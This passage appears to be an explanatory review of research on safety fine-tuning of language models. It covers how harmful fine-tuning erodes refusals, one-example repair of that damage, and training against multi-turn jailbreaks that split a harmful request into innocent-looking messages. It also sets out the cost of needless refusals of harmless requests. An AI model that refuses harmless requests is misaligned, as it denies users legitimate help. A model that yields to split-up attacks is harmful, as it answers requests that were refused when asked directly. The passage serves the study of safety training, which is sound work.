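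More examples do not always make a model safer either. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed the same project's safety examples into Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 percent without safety examples to 21.8 percent with 250 and 19.7 percent with 500, but it was 22.1 percent with 1,000. All of these rates were well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

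In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues reported that a single example could repair a model's safety training. The example was a question about getting past security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on other data, which weakened its safety training, and then trained it on this one example for ten passes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered after the first fine-tuning and then after training on the one example.

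| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |
| Summaries of chat messages | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

The repair took a minute or two of computing time and hardly changed performance on the task the model had just learned. Llama's summary score stayed at 71.3, and Qwen's fell only from 73.9 to 73.6. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, though with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts.

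Training on one refusal after the damage was done therefore worked better than mixing 100 refusals in with the harmful examples did in 2023. The models were different, but the timing probably matters too. In a mixture, harmful answers and refusals push the model in opposite directions throughout training, whereas a separate final stage has no harmful examples to counteract the refusal.

The choice of example matters somewhat. Zhang, He and colleagues used an algorithm to choose theirs from 256 candidates, aiming for a model that would respond to harmful requests as the original model did and perform its new task as the fine-tuned model did. They also tried examples from single categories on a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2 percent of harmful requests. A refusal about malware lowered the rate to 16.4 percent and one about financial advice lowered it to 15.2 percent, while three general refusals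 lowered it to between 0 and 0.3 percent.

Using more safety examples made the result worse overall. In tests on three models that had learned to write database queries from data containing 100 harmful examples, the additional safety examples hardly improved safety and noticeably reduced query accuracy.

It is less clear whether the repaired models overcorrected. They answered fewer harmful requests than the undamaged originals had, so the repair left them more cautious than they were before the damage. The researchers did not test them on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a related experiment, they applied the correction directly to the parameters and varied its strength. Strengths of 1.0 to 1.2 worked well, but above 1.2 the model began to refuse too many harmless requests. In the sample conversation they published, the repaired model's refusal ended with almost the same advice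 as the training example, much as BlenderBot repeated its stock apology.

### Restoring an old behaviour and teaching a new one

One example is enough because the model already knows how to refuse. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters would alter the loss fastest. Zhang, He and colleagues split the gradient of a refusal into separate components and calculated how much of it the strongest $k$ components account for:

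$$\text{share}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i^2}{\sum_{i}s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of component $i$, in order from strongest to weakest. Twenty components accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient in four models, although each layer has thousands. The components for a single general refusal also overlapped with those for the whole set of safety examples (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). Different refusals therefore change the model in nearly the same way. The researchers report that this change is almost the opposite of the one made by harmful fine-tuning, and a single refusal can undo most of the harmful change.

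The explanation is consistent with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful content. It also implies that the method is limited by the safety training a model already had. Mistral answered 23.6 percent of harmful requests before the damage and 16.4 percent after the repair, so the example did not make it as safe as Llama. The LLaMA models of 2023 had no safety training to restore, which may be why they needed hundreds of examples.

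Most recovery responses are also harder to learn than refusals. The same short refusal is acceptable after almost any harmful request, but a good reply to an objection has to address what the user objected to. Training on one apology would probably produce a model that gives the same apology to everyone. Developers can use the one-example result to repair a model's refusals after training it on breakdown data, but not to decide how many breakdown conversations to collect.

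### SaFeR-Steer: training on conversations that change

A model that refuses a harmful request made in a single message may still answer it when a user splits it into several innocent-looking ones. Developers need to know whether preventing this requires training on whole conversations, which are more expensive to build than single exchanges. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) argues that it does. The experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text.

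The researchers had language models expand single questions about images into conversations of up to ten turns. Some conversations were harmless, some hid a harmful aim, and some used stronger forms of pressure. GPT-4o-mini then adapted the user's messages to the conversation so far, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the replies. The researchers kept a conversation only if every reply was safe and the replies were helpful enough on average, which left 12,934 for supervised fine-tuning.

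Reinforcement learning on another 2,000 conversations followed. Here a tutor model scored each reply and wrote the next user message in response to it, so the pressure shifted towards the model's current weaknesses. The reward for a conversation combined the lowest score of any reply with the average:

$$R=\lambda\,\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.7, which makes the conversation look acceptable despite the bad reply. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is only 0.4.

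The most informative experiment compared single-turn with multi-turn training data for the 3-billion-parameter version. GPT-5-nano graded the replies, and the table shows the percentage of conversations that passed each test.

| Training data | Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| Single exchanges | Supervised | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| Single exchanges | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.1 | 32.4 |
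| Conversations | Supervised | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Conversations | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 70.2 |

Conversations were clearly better training data than single exchanges, and reinforcement learning on single exchanges made the model worse. However, the average conversation in the supervised data has about six replies, and the model learns from all of them. Unless the single-turn version had about six times as many examples, some of the advantage may come from the larger amount of text rather than the multi-turn format.

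Full training also improved the models on single questions. The share of safe answers rose from 48.3 to 81.8 percent for the smaller model and from 56.2 to 87.9 percent for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. Conversation data therefore did not make the models less safe on simple requests.

The adaptive user messages contributed much less than the supervised stage. The smaller model passed 55.5 percent of the safety tests with the full method, 51.1 percent without the adaptive messages, and 24.5 percent without the supervised stage. A developer with a limited budget could start with fixed conversations and get most of the benefit.

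The case for conversation data is weaker for the larger model. SaFeR-VLM, an existing method that uses single exchanges, passed 55.2 percent of the safety tests for conversations. Supervised fine-tuning on the new conversations passed 50.3 percent, while the full method passed 64.9 percent. Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn supervision is necessary, but these results show only that it helps.

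The safety test is also fairly lenient about isolated failures. It requires an average of at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, so a conversation with nine perfect replies and one that scores 1 would pass. Elsewhere, the researchers count any score below 2 as a failure. They report that the method also reduced the share of conversations with any unsafe reply.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, likewise found that single-turn safety training did not carry over reliably to conversations. They generated 11,270 conversations with images and used 7,000 of them for reinforcement learning. They sampled eight replies to each user message and gave more weight to turns where some replies were safe and others were not. Attack success fell by over 10 percent, and helpfulness rose by at least 13 percent. Their method differed from its competitors in both data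 and reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using conversations.

### TRACE: training on single exchanges

In *TRACE*, published in October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion. They trained five open models on only 400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a rejected one, and tested them on seven kinds of multi-turn attack. In five of these, another model adapted its messages to the replies.

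| | SaFeR-Steer | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 and 7 billion parameters, with images | 1 to 27 billion parameters |
| Training data | 14,934 conversations | 400 single requests with two answers each |
| Main measure | conversations with high average safety | attacks that get at least one harmful reply |

TRACE changes how the model learns from each pair. It gives more weight to tokens in the safe answer that help to bring about a refusal. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. The difference at token $j$ of the safe answer is

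$$r_j=\log p_{\text{original}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})-\log p_{\text{copy}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

and the token also gets credit for what comes after it:

$$G_j=r_j+\lambda\,G_{j+1}$$

In a simplified example, the two-token answer "I cannot" has differences of 0.6 for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot". With $\lambda=0.5$, "cannot" scores 1.0 and "I" scores 0.6 plus half of 1.0, or 1.1. The opening word counts for more because it leads to the refusal. In the rejected answer, TRACE picks out the tokens whose probability has risen most since training began and makes them and some probable alternatives less likely. It adds a penalty that discourages large changes to the model instead of mixing in ordinary conversation.

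The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is averaged over the seven kinds of attack. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the last column shows how often the model refused the harmless requests in XSTest. W-DOOR is an earlier method that also gives some tokens more weight.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 67.8% | 5.5% |
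| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% | 67.5% | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 58.9% | 67.2% | – |
| W-DOOR | 59.3% | 67.6% | 11.8% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 66.7% | 17.2% |
| TRACE with another penalty setting | 31.3% | – | 12.2% |

All the methods used the same 400 requests, but only TRACE made the model much harder to attack over several turns. Without the special weighting of the safe answer, attack success was 50.4 percent. The training method may therefore be part of the reason single-turn data failed in earlier work. Nobody has yet combined TRACE's method with conversation data, and the combination could work better than either alone.

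TRACE still leaves many attacks successful. One kind succeeded 76.7 percent of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B, down from 95.0 percent. The test is stricter than the one for SaFeR-Steer, because a single harmful reply counts as a failure. If the chance of failure at each turn is at least $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is at least

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If a model has a probability $p=0.05$ of failing on each turn, independently of the other turns, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten turns. A model that looks safe on single requests can therefore fail often in long conversations, even if its chance of failing on each turn never rises.

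The published results also appear to contain copying errors. The original Qwen-3.5-27B and the original Llama-3.1-8B have identical figures on all seven attacks, and several results for competing methods are the same for different models. This makes the improvement over the original model uncertain for at least one of the two, but does not affect the comparison between TRACE and direct preference optimisation on Llama.

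### What needless refusals cost

With its default settings, TRACE roughly tripled the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama refused. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many such requests a service receives for each attack. If it receives 100, TRACE would cause about 11.8 more needless refusals than the original model and prevent 0.33 successful attacks, or about 36 refusals for each attack prevented. The other penalty setting would cause about 23 for each attack prevented. A service with few attackers and many users who make such harmless requests might reasonably choose that setting, or neither.

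SaFeR-Steer's helpfulness scores cannot replace this kind of test because they don't show how often the model refuses harmless questions. A reply to a harmful request can earn a good score by refusing and suggesting something safer, which is a good way to refuse.

In *Suan*, published in September, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) attribute part of the problem to preference training itself. Direct preference optimisation rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and the model can do this while making both less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. In an invented example, both responses start with a probability of 0.10. If the preferred one falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001, the preferred response becomes 50 times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss improves. Yet the model now gives the preferred response half as often,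 and the lost probability has moved to responses that nobody chose.

Another cause is that training continues to push on pairs the model already gets right. Apart from a constant factor, the weight of a pair in direct preference optimisation is

$$w_{\text{DPO}}=\sigma\!\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

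At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the model already prefers the right response. Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, looks at the model's current preference instead:

$$w_{\text{Suan}}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}-\tau\right)$$

They set $\tau$ to 1. If the model gives the safe response 20 times the probability of the harmful one, the weight is about 0.02. If the ratio is reversed, the weight is about 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the model's mistakes. A second term in the loss keeps both responses' probabilities close to their original values, which limits displacement.

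The researchers compared Suan with direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SafeDPO, on models from eight families. Direct preference optimisation and SafeDPO made the models very safe, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. IPO caused few needless refusals but improved safety only slightly. Suan was nearly as safe as direct preference optimisation without its increase in needless refusals or its loss of quality. All the methods trained on the same preference data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference in refusals.

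The comparison somewhat favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings through their own tests, while the other methods used the defaults from their original papers. However, they also varied $\beta$ for Suan, direct preference optimisation and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, and Suan caused fewer needless refusals and gave more helpful answers at every value. Suan changes both the weighting and the limit on displacement, so it is hard to tell which of them reduces needless refusals.
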